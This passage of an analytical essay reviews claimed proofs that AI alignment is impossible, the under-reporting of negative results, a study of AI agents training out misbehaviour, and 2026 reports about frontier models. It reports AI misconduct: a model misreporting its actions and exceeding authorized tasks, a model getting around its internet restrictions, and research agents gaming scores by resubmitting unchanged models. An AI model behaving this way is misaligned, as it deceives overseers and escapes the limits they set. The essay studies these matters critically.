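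They also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, and infer that nobody can decide whether it will do harm. This doesn't follow, because a machine that runs whatever program it receives, throws away the result and prints 0 can also simulate every program, yet it obviously never prints a 1. Such a machine is useless, because people want an AI whose results they can act on. The practical problem is how much usefulness developers must give up to get a system they can check, and neither Turing's result nor Rice's covers that.

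The word "contained" in the paper's title has a strict meaning. To contain a machine, a controller must block it whenever it would do harm and allow it to act in all other cases. A controller that blocked everything would prevent all harm but would not meet this definition.

### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and propose building AIs whose alignment can be decided. They represent alignment by a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and approves or rejects the output. Developers would start with components they have proved to have some desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems with that property this way.

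A basic neural network, for example, performs a fixed number of simple calculations and then stops. If its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and have the judge check every output. This is infeasible in practice, because an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the system produces it, and replacing any output that the judge rejects with a harmless default. Every output then satisfies the judge, but the system needs more computing and becomes somewhat less useful.

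How much this protects people depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty. For example, a judge that could not recognize the camera tampering in Christiano's failure stories would approve it.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), also discusses AI agents, which call a language model repeatedly and act on each answer. An agent may never stop, even though every call does. This version proposes limiting the agent to something like 2⁸⁰ steps, which a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would finish in two weeks. The agent must then enter one of a few final states, perhaps 32, that specialists have examined. Even with these restrictions, a judge that assesses one output at a time may approve every step of a harmful sequence.

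Melo and colleagues are clear that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. Halting means only that a computer could eventually determine whether the system is misaligned, and this may take far too long. Strictly speaking, the same is true of every real computer, because its memory is finite. The practical obstacle is therefore time, and undecidability is at most a sign that checking might take too long.

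In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi makes a similar distinction. No procedure can verify that an arbitrary agent, which someone may have hacked, will never do anything catastrophic if it can run forever. But a randomized procedure can check in a reasonable time whether the agent is safe over any fixed number of steps. Nayebi therefore recommends checking the agent often, over a short period each time. This should help if each check covers the situations the agent will meet next, which is easier to ensure in a test environment than in the open world.

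### What a general theorem denies

Rice's theorem covers every program, but it rules out only a procedure that always finishes with a correct yes-or-no answer. It doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". General theorems often gain breadth this way. Some method will usually do reasonably well on some systems, so a claim about all systems is much easier to prove if success means perfection. The theorem about training that never makes a reply impossible is similar, since it covers many methods but rules out only a harm probability of exactly zero.

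Brcic and Yampolskiy provide a way to test this pattern, because their survey sorts impossibility results into five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Source of the impossibility | Example | What the example denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite rules cannot settle every question of some type | Rice's theorem | A test that is right about every program |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Limits on inferring preferences | Finding the cause from the data alone |
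| Induction | Finite experience fits many hypotheses | No-free-lunch theorems | A learning method that beats the others on average over all possible problems |
| Trade-offs | Desirable conditions conflict | Arrow's theorem on voting | A rule that meets all the conditions |
| Intractability | The task takes too much time or memory | No-flattening theorems | Replacing certain deep networks with shallow ones of similar size |

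Results about deduction fit this pattern best, and the no-free-lunch theorems are an exception. They rule out something modest, but they do so by giving equal weight to every possible problem, including those with no structure to learn. Learning methods work in practice because real problems have structure. So a theorem can also be broad because it rests on an unrealistic premise.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also grade how well each result is established. Of the 44 results in their main table, they mark at least a dozen as unproved or not rigorously proved. Several of these are among the closest to the popular claim that people cannot control advanced AI. They question the definition of "superhuman" in a result about the unpredictability of superhuman AI. They list the claim that AI is unexplainable as unproved, and say it depends on treating an explanation as a proof.

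They mark the uncontrollability of AI as loosely proved "under degenerate conditions". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy gives the example of someone ordering an AI to disobey. The AI cannot carry out this order, because obeying it would also mean disobeying it. So no AI can follow every conceivable order, but failing to follow this one endangers no one.

#### A trilemma for checkers

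Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable all at once when a system's inputs are open-ended, although any two of these properties are possible together. A checker is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

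Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem does not apply to the language models in use, because their precision and input length are limited. For these models, Agarwal's argument is about computing time and relies on an earlier proof that checking simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete. Most experts believe that any exact method for such a problem must take impractically long in some cases, though it may be quick in others.

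The rest of the argument concerns evidence. Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically when x is below 0.04 or above 0.06, so a checker that tests only those inputs cannot tell them apart. More generally, n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems might fall inside it.

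But a checker that knows the standard can test x = 0.05, where the two systems give different outputs. If it can read the system's settings, it only needs to compare θ with 0.05. So this part of the argument applies only to a checker that sees just the outputs and doesn't know which inputs matter. Agarwal's own examples of sound and complete checkers read a network's weights. Developers of large networks are often limited in the same way as the checker that sees only outputs, because nobody fully understands the weights. Interpretability researchers are trying to change that, so Agarwal is too quick to say that engineering will never remove this barrier.

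Agarwal also ran an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. A fast checking method certified a required property on 49% of a region but gave no verdict on 64% or more of it. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma. But the 32 units divide the plane of possible inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so an exact check would be quick. The experiment shows the limits of one fast method but gives little evidence about whether a better checker could exist.

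*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims that the trilemma holds even when everything is finite. Its proof concerns the hardest specifications that a certain logical language can express. Developers can choose an easier specification, as long as it still captures what they care about.

The trilemma is most useful as advice about safety claims. Agarwal recommends that anyone making one state which of the three properties they have relaxed and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. The figure came from an internal set of test requests and put no limit on how often the model would fail on other requests.

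#### From worst cases to real risks

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) brings together results by Agarwal, Alfonseca and colleagues, and several others. Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. He grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. "Not solvable" here means that no general guarantee is available across open-ended conditions. Großmann considers the worst case the right test for such a guarantee because it has to hold in rare and difficult situations as well as typical ones.

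Großmann accepts that approximate alignment is good enough for many applications, but points out that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, that a failing AI might copy itself, and that competition may favour systems that spread at the expense of alignment. These are good reasons for concern, but they are empirical claims, and their importance depends on failure rates, which the theorems do not establish.

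Großmann also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to give quantitative guarantees. Großmann objects that the guarantees are only as good as the specification and the world model. This limits the proposal, but a conditional guarantee could still be valuable where the conditions are easy to meet, as in a factory or a power station.

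Großmann argues that even perfectly aligning each AI might not be enough, because aligned systems can produce harmful results together. In one cited study, pressure to conform drove populations of AI agents towards the opposite of their default positions. This argument does not depend on demanding perfection, but Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

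### Broad theorems that deny a modest standard

A theorem would be more worrying if it covered a wide range of AIs and ruled out something short of perfection. The bounds in Nayebi (2026), *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, come close. They apply even to ideal agents that need to reach only approximate agreement. However, they show only that agreement can require a lot of resources, and those resources may be available.

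Nayebi's summary appears on the forum LessWrong as *from barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*. A commenter there suggested that a model's initial training on text might already have supplied most of the required communication. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever that communication takes place. The commenter agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

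A rough calculation supports the commenter. With 1,000 objectives, two agents and a billion situations to distinguish, Nayebi's larger bound for ideal agents is proportional to 1,000 × 2² × 10⁹, or 4 × 10¹². If the constant of proportionality is modest, the bound is far below 10¹⁵ bits. But the text would also have to contain the right information, and Nayebi's bounds for agents with limited computing power can be vastly larger.

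Großmann cites two other results that rule out modest goals. Sarah Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This rules out even a fairly good filter, but only for models constructed this way. A broader, game-theoretic result by Mattsson and colleagues shows that if an AI cannot tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the first group also helps the second. This result depends mostly on the premise that the AI cannot tell users apart, which a company can weaken by checking who its users are.

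Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about preferences also rules out some imperfect solutions, not just perfect ones, but only for a machine that relies solely on behaviour and simplicity. Developers must change a premise to avoid the limits in all these cases, so it matters a great deal whether they can.

### Why some researchers look for general proofs

Yampolskiy argues that nobody has formally established that people can control advanced AI. He and Brcic recommend that safety research start from hypothesized limits on AI and work back to current technology, because researchers who react to each new system will always be catching up. The title of Remmelt Ellen's forum post, *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, also raises the possibility that advanced AI can't be controlled.

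The case for this work holds whether or not any existing proof succeeds. Most alignment researchers work as if a solution exists. If none does, their progress on particular methods could encourage companies to build systems that nobody will be able to control, and more such progress might never reveal the mistake. At least some people in the field should therefore test whether the problem can be solved.

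Ellen's own doubts draw on Forrest Landry's argument, called substrate-needs convergence. Landry argues that machines able to sustain themselves would gradually change their surroundings to suit their own upkeep, until people could no longer survive there. In a comment on the post, Ellen acknowledges that Landry's answers about Rice's theorem need more explanation. The theorem could at most show that no general procedure would detect such a change in every case. It could not show whether the change would happen, which depends on how machines develop.

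Sceptics expect few general theorems to hold under useful premises. One reason to agree is that a theorem about every possible AI has to cover the program that prints 0 and stops, so it cannot show that every AI is dangerous. It needs a premise that excludes harmless programs, such as that the AI is highly capable. Nobody has found a mathematical definition of capability that implies danger. Alfonseca and colleagues used the ability to simulate any program as their definition, but an old laptop also has that ability if we ignore its memory limits.

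This makes success unlikely, but it doesn't mean nobody should try. Funding a few researchers costs little compared with funding the rest of the field, and a failed attempt may still show which premise about capability a proof would need. The larger risk is that people will accept a bad proof.

### A proof that goes too far

A universal approximator is a type of neural network that can match any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough units. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, claims that every useful one must contain dense catastrophic failures, and compares this limit with the law of physics that rules out perpetual motion. Yao infers that debate, interpretability and AI-assisted alignment research are hopeless.

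In the main proof, Yao first claims that almost every smooth function is full of places where a small change in the input causes an abrupt change in the output, and then that real tasks require such functions. Since universal approximators can imitate any continuous function, including unstable ones, Yao concludes that any useful network must fail catastrophically.

A network that can imitate an unstable function will not necessarily do so. Universal approximators can also imitate the function that always outputs 0, but this does not mean that every useful network always outputs 0. Yao therefore also needs the claim that real tasks are themselves unstable.

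The evidence for that claim is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. The right answer stays the same, though, since a photograph of a cat with a few slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a cat. Adversarial examples therefore show networks failing to match a stable task, which is a real problem but the opposite of what the proof requires.

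The word "catastrophic" also changes meaning, from an abrupt change in output in the theorem to a dangerous failure in the conclusion. An abrupt change may be harmless or even necessary, as when a thermostat turns on the heating. For the most common networks, Yao counts as catastrophic any input near a point where one of the units switches on. The output's rate of change shifts at such a point, but the output itself does not jump.

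Yao attributes the claim about smooth functions to the mathematician Hassler Whitney, without citing a particular work. Whitney's well-known 1955 theorem suggests the opposite, since it shows that typical smooth maps from one plane to another have exceptional points only along certain curves, so nearly all points are ordinary.

Yao's numbers also cast doubt on the definition of safety. In one example, Yao calculates that the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.000028, where complexity means the number of units or parameters. A network with a single unit is about 35,000 times too large, even if it always gives the same output. It is more reasonable to infer from this that something is wrong with the definition than to infer, as Yao does, that no non-trivial network can be safe.

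Towards the end, Yao concedes that networks are useful and that a random input is unlikely to trigger a failure. The remaining claim is that some inputs will always produce unpredictable behaviour. That is plausible for current networks, but the proof does not establish it.

An earlier preprint by the same researcher, *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), counts a system as safe only if no possible input can lead to catastrophic harm. It claims that impossibility results for this standard generally still hold when a small error rate is allowed. If so, these theorems would be far more important. But suppose developers need to know only whether a network fails on fewer than one in a million of the inputs it will receive. If they test it on three million random inputs and it passes every time, they can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below that limit. This kind of testing poses serious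 difficulties, though no theorem makes them insurmountable. Developers would have to judge three million outputs correctly, use test inputs that resemble real ones, and deal separately with attackers who search for failures.

### Questions to ask of an impossibility claim

The gaps in these arguments suggest some questions for anyone who meets a new claim that alignment is impossible:

- Does the proof show that no single procedure works for every system, or that no system can be safe?
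- What standard of success does it deny, and how much would it matter to fall slightly short?
- What does it assume that developers cannot do, such as read the weights, choose the design or limit the running time?
- Do the important words mean the same thing in the proof and in the conclusion?
- If the result concerns the worst case, does anything push real systems towards it, such as an attacker or the training process?
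- Would the same reasoning condemn something harmless, such as the program that prints 0 and stops?

These questions apply to journal papers too. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, claim to prove that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI, using Turing's result and the logician Kurt Gödel's theorems about what mathematics cannot prove. Those results imply that no procedure can predict the behaviour of every such system. But the inference from "undecidable" to "misaligned" fails the first question on the list, because a system can be hard to predict and still be aligned, and developers may be able to build one that is easier to predict than most.

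Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend a variety of AIs with different goals, so that none becomes dominant. They tested the idea in ten ethical debates with a total of 1,029 comments. Openly available models often changed their opinions when other AIs argued subversive positions, while proprietary models rarely did so when a human expert provoked them. The two groups faced different provocateurs, so differences between the models may not explain the whole result. Frequent changes of opinion are also weak evidence that a mixture of AIs would be safer. The theorem does not show that aligning each system is hopeless, so the recommendation has to rest on experiments like these.

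## What happens to a negative result once it is found?

Many negative results never reach anyone who could use them. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described the "file drawer" problem, in which journals print the studies that found an effect and researchers leave the rest in a drawer. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects estimates of the problem's size. In one set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, about two-thirds of the null results were never written up. In psychology, 96% of a sample of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

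Unpublished failures distort estimates of whether a method works. Suppose twenty groups test the same useless method, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a benefit by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one group will see a benefit, and on average one will. If that group publishes but only a third of the other nineteen do, readers find one success and about six failures, or only the success if none of the nineteen publish.

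### Which failures get published

Machine learning has a similar problem. Lee cites a review of 82 articles about using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak baseline.

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, distinguish between new methods that do no better than existing ones and trusted existing methods that do worse than expected. They think failures of existing methods are easier to publish, and the useful failures they describe are of this kind. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that a common type of network for processing sequences had trouble learning from events many steps back because the training signal faded on the way. Three years later Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber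 introduced a design meant to avoid this.

Alignment research may well have the same imbalance. The Sleeper Agents study and the work by Wen and colleagues on misleading answers both concern training methods that companies already use. Someone who invents a new safety technique and finds that it does nothing has a much less interesting result to report. If those failures go unreported, untried ideas will look better relative to the methods in use than they really are. Finding no dangerous behaviour in a test is also less striking than finding some, so the literature on misbehaving models could be selective too.

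One objection is that knowing a method fails in one set-up is worth less than knowing it works in one, because the failure might come from a bug or badly chosen settings. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a small gain can also depend on lucky settings or a favourable choice of data. They are right that both need careful experiments, but the two cases are not quite symmetrical, because a developer needs only one set-up in which a method reliably works to use it, but has to consider all the untried set-ups before dismissing it.

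One proposal is to review papers in two rounds. Reviewers would first judge the idea and the experimental design, and would see the results only in the second round. Another is that researchers who report a failure should analyse why it happened, or at least offer a guess and say how others might check it.

Better reviewing will not help if researchers prefer to keep quiet about their failures. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model of competing researchers, in which publishing failures benefits both the researchers and society unless the competition is winner-takes-all. The race between AI companies to release models is close to winner-takes-all, because a company gains when a rival spends months on a dead end. Companies might have more reason to share failures of safety methods, since an accident at one company can hurt the others.

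### Whether language models make failures worth publishing

Lee argues that leaving negative results unpublished made sense when finding a record of someone else's failure took more effort than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search and compare such records at a scale no human reader could manage.

Lee also argues in the preprint that models trained mostly on reports of success may overestimate how often experiments succeed. This would matter to anyone who uses a model to choose a project or review a paper. One group improved a model's predictions of chemical reactions by including failed reactions in its training data, which is some evidence that failures are useful for training. Lee reports no test of the wider argument but proposes one, in which models would estimate the chances of success of 200 to 500 clinical trials without seeing the results.

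Publishing every failure could be worse than publishing none, because careless reports would make the good ones hard to find. Lee would therefore sort failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and ambiguous cases. Many failed alignment experiments would start out ambiguous. DeepMind's sparse autoencoder result did, and its researchers needed further experiments to narrow down the causes. That work takes time, and a researcher whose method has just failed has little incentive to do it.

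The Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected submissions in 2026, gives researchers one incentive to publish negative results. Its editors say they would like more of them, including impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published work. They will also consider failed attempts to formalize an idea if the researcher can explain why they failed. However, a paper's main claim must still matter after any mention of a particular model, dataset or benchmark is removed from it.

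The journal's editors plan to decline interpretability findings that come without a formal claim about what such findings can establish, and training techniques that researchers judge mainly by performance. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues about contrast-consistent search would easily meet the requirement for a formal claim, but DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on harmful requests probably would not. The policy makes sense for a journal that wants its papers to outlast current models, but it excludes most null results, which are the results most likely to go unpublished.

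### What automated researchers do with their failures

AI systems can now run alignment experiments themselves, which changes how much is lost when one fails. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. AI agents searched for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of open models with two to seven billion parameters.

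| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it otherwise treats as false when put under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
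| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

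The gap is the difference between the untrained model's score on a test and a perfect score. If a model starts at 0.6 and training raises it to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and none on another would therefore score zero.

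Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing its score. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that trained on test data or copied a stronger model. Training took about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scored the model.

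The best methods also improved results for all ten failures on a test the agents never saw, and they still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Some problems were much harder than others. Chen and colleagues report 44 attempts on reward hacking and 221 on sycophancy, and the best result on sycophancy was far worse.

The scoring program rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. The winning methods passed this check, but that is itself a null result from a fairly weak test. Chen and colleagues say the check could only catch drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was large enough for the check to catch, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten.

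#### The comparison with people

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

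The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise a method after every result, while the humans submitted an idea once and never saw its results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Even if all the methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck, compared with about one for the best of four human ideas.

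In a separate experiment, agents started from a human idea in thirty runs and chose their own direction in another thirty. The two groups did about equally well, although both could read the same human-written literature.

#### A record of every attempt

The agents posted each result to a shared forum along with the code, and each agent kept a file of what it had tried. This gave them the kind of record that human researchers lack. When the researchers removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey lowered the share from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison uses single runs, so the differences are only suggestive. The forum also contained successful methods, so the drop doesn't show how much of its value came from the failures.

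Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by agents. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score. This resembles the file-drawer problem, because the agent acted much like a scientist who repeats an experiment until it works and reports only the last attempt. The researchers could catch this because they had complete logs, but readers of a published paper usually cannot see how many attempts came before the reported result.

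#### Whether cheap failures are worth keeping

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960. In most of the searches, that was about $4 to $6 for each method the agents tried, not counting the computing time for training. The human researchers received $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours of work on an idea.

When an experiment costs only $5, a single failure is hardly worth looking up. If a search has a one in five chance of finding a record of the same failed experiment, the search is worth up to a fifth of the experiment's cost, which is $240 for a $1,200 experiment but $1 for a $5 one. Cheaper experiments therefore weaken Lee's argument for publishing individual failures, unless the cost of searching falls just as fast.

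A complete record can still be valuable. One failure after half an hour of training might be due to a bug, bad luck or too little training. But two hundred failures with their code attached could show that a whole family of methods stops improving at the same point, whatever the details. The full list also gives the number of attempts, which a researcher needs to judge how much of the best result is due to luck.

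A long list of failures may cover only a few ideas. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Two hundred attempts of this sort are good evidence about only one family of methods. When agents could propose only unusual methods, their scores were as good or better, so they had not run out of useful ideas.

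A shared record can also spread mistakes. If Grok 4.5 had posted the results that its scaling bug spoiled, other agents might have dropped the same sound idea.

Some failures will remain expensive. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, and new or rare problems may have no test that agents can use to measure their progress. As a first step towards larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. When each attempt on a model of that size takes weeks, a single failure is worth publishing because it would save others money.

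### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A company deciding whether to release a model can use findings that are too narrow for a journal. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use external tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

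These findings came from one company's tests of one model, but they were enough for the decision because OpenAI did not need to know why the model behaved this way, or whether similar training would have the same effect on other models. OpenAI could also wait, because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra. In 2025, by contrast, it had released its flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

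The findings settled very little about how to train such models. Jain told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. If training for persistence always makes a model more likely to carry on without permission, every company that builds AI agents has a problem. But OpenAI might have chosen the rewards badly in this case, and one model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

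OpenAI seems to have treated the fault as correctable. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. The decision to shelve Astra did not extend to Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, which the company upgraded to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference in late September, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

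In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 versions of both models. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. These levels measure how much harm a model's abilities could do, and a very capable model might still follow its instructions, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI had corrected the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

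Outside researchers could learn something about the training method only if they knew what OpenAI changed between versions, how often each fault occurred, and whether correcting one made another worse. A company can make a good decision about its own model without releasing any of this, and its competitors may then repeat the mistake.

### Three ways to turn failure into policy

Governments usually make rules for whole categories of AI, so they need broader evidence than OpenAI did. People who hope negative results will persuade governments disagree about how broad that evidence must be.

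Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* considered a range of scenarios, from optimistic to pessimistic. In the pessimistic one, AI safety is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves or choose its values. Anthropic wrote that its role would be to provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic case, the world might halt AI progress while safety research continued.

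Evidence for the pessimistic scenario would have to cover many methods and show either that their failures had a common cause or that a thorough search had found nothing better. The Sleeper Agents study, which Anthropic led, contributes to such evidence but covers only a few standard training methods. Results from automated researchers are encouraging for misbehaviour that people can already measure, but they cannot rule out the pessimistic scenario because, as Anthropic warned, it might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

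Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, since it sells the kind of system that such evidence might stop. The 2023 statement did not specify how much evidence would be enough to raise the alarm.

#### Stopping because current methods fail

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence now. It argues that current methods will not align such a system and that a failure would kill everyone. It does not claim that alignment is impossible. MIRI came to this position partly through its own negative results. In 2020 it announced that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and by early 2024 it was prioritising policy and public communication over research.

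How much evidence the argument needs depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the best available method works, G the gain from building superintelligence now instead of later, and L the loss if it goes wrong. Building now is the better choice only if

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(G + L).

p has to be above 0.5 if the loss would be as large as the gain, and above 0.99 if the loss would be 99 times as large. Someone who accepts the 0.99 threshold doesn't need to prove that every method fails. A few good demonstrations of failure, together with the fact that no method has been tested on superintelligence, are enough to keep p below it.

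Someone can therefore accept every negative result MIRI cites and still reject its conclusion. They might expect early failures to be small enough to learn from, which would make L smaller. They might also doubt that a halt would hold, and expect that refusing to build would leave the task to someone less careful. More failed experiments would do little to settle either disagreement.

#### Hoping for a proof

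Some people who want to stop AI development hope for a proof that nobody can align or control advanced AI. Without such a proof, MIRI's opponents can always reply that a better method may turn up.

A proof that alignment is impossible would have to cover every dangerously capable AI that someone might build and rule out even a modest standard of safety, which no existing proof does. It would also support a permanent halt, which is much more to ask of governments than a halt that can end once researchers learn how to align AI.

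The public would mostly have to take such a proof on trust, and experts sometimes misjudge what a proof establishes. Physicists relied for decades on von Neumann's flawed argument against hidden variables, and many readers of *Perceptrons* believed it had proved more than it did. These cases suggest that even a bad proof can change what people work on. If campaigners promoted a proof that turned out to be wrong, people would be less willing to listen to their other arguments.

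An impossibility theorem about fairness became part of a public argument over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as higher risk more often than white ones. The company that made it replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that a score generally can't be fair in both of these ways if the groups reoffend at different rates.

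Suppose a program is used on two groups of 100 people. In each group, it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend. In the first group, 50 people will reoffend. The program flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who will not reoffend. In the second group, 20 people will reoffend. The program flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 80 who will not reoffend.

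The theorem helped people understand why both sides could cite accurate figures, and researchers began to argue about which kind of fairness matters more. American courts kept using risk scores. A proof about AI control might have a similar effect, and people who want to build the technology might argue for a lower standard of control instead of giving up.

#### What officials have responded to

In 2026, incidents drew a more visible response than theorems did. That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Asianet Newsable reported that by late September a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Rai notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, also called for slower AI development that month. The timing suggests but does not prove that the incidents contributed to these responses, and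 neither a hearing nor a call to slow down restricts anyone.

When an incident did stop work, the interruption was short. In September an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. It then had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was a reasonable response to a fault in the restrictions. People who want a longer halt would need to persuade OpenAI or a government that such repairs won't fix the cause of the next failure.
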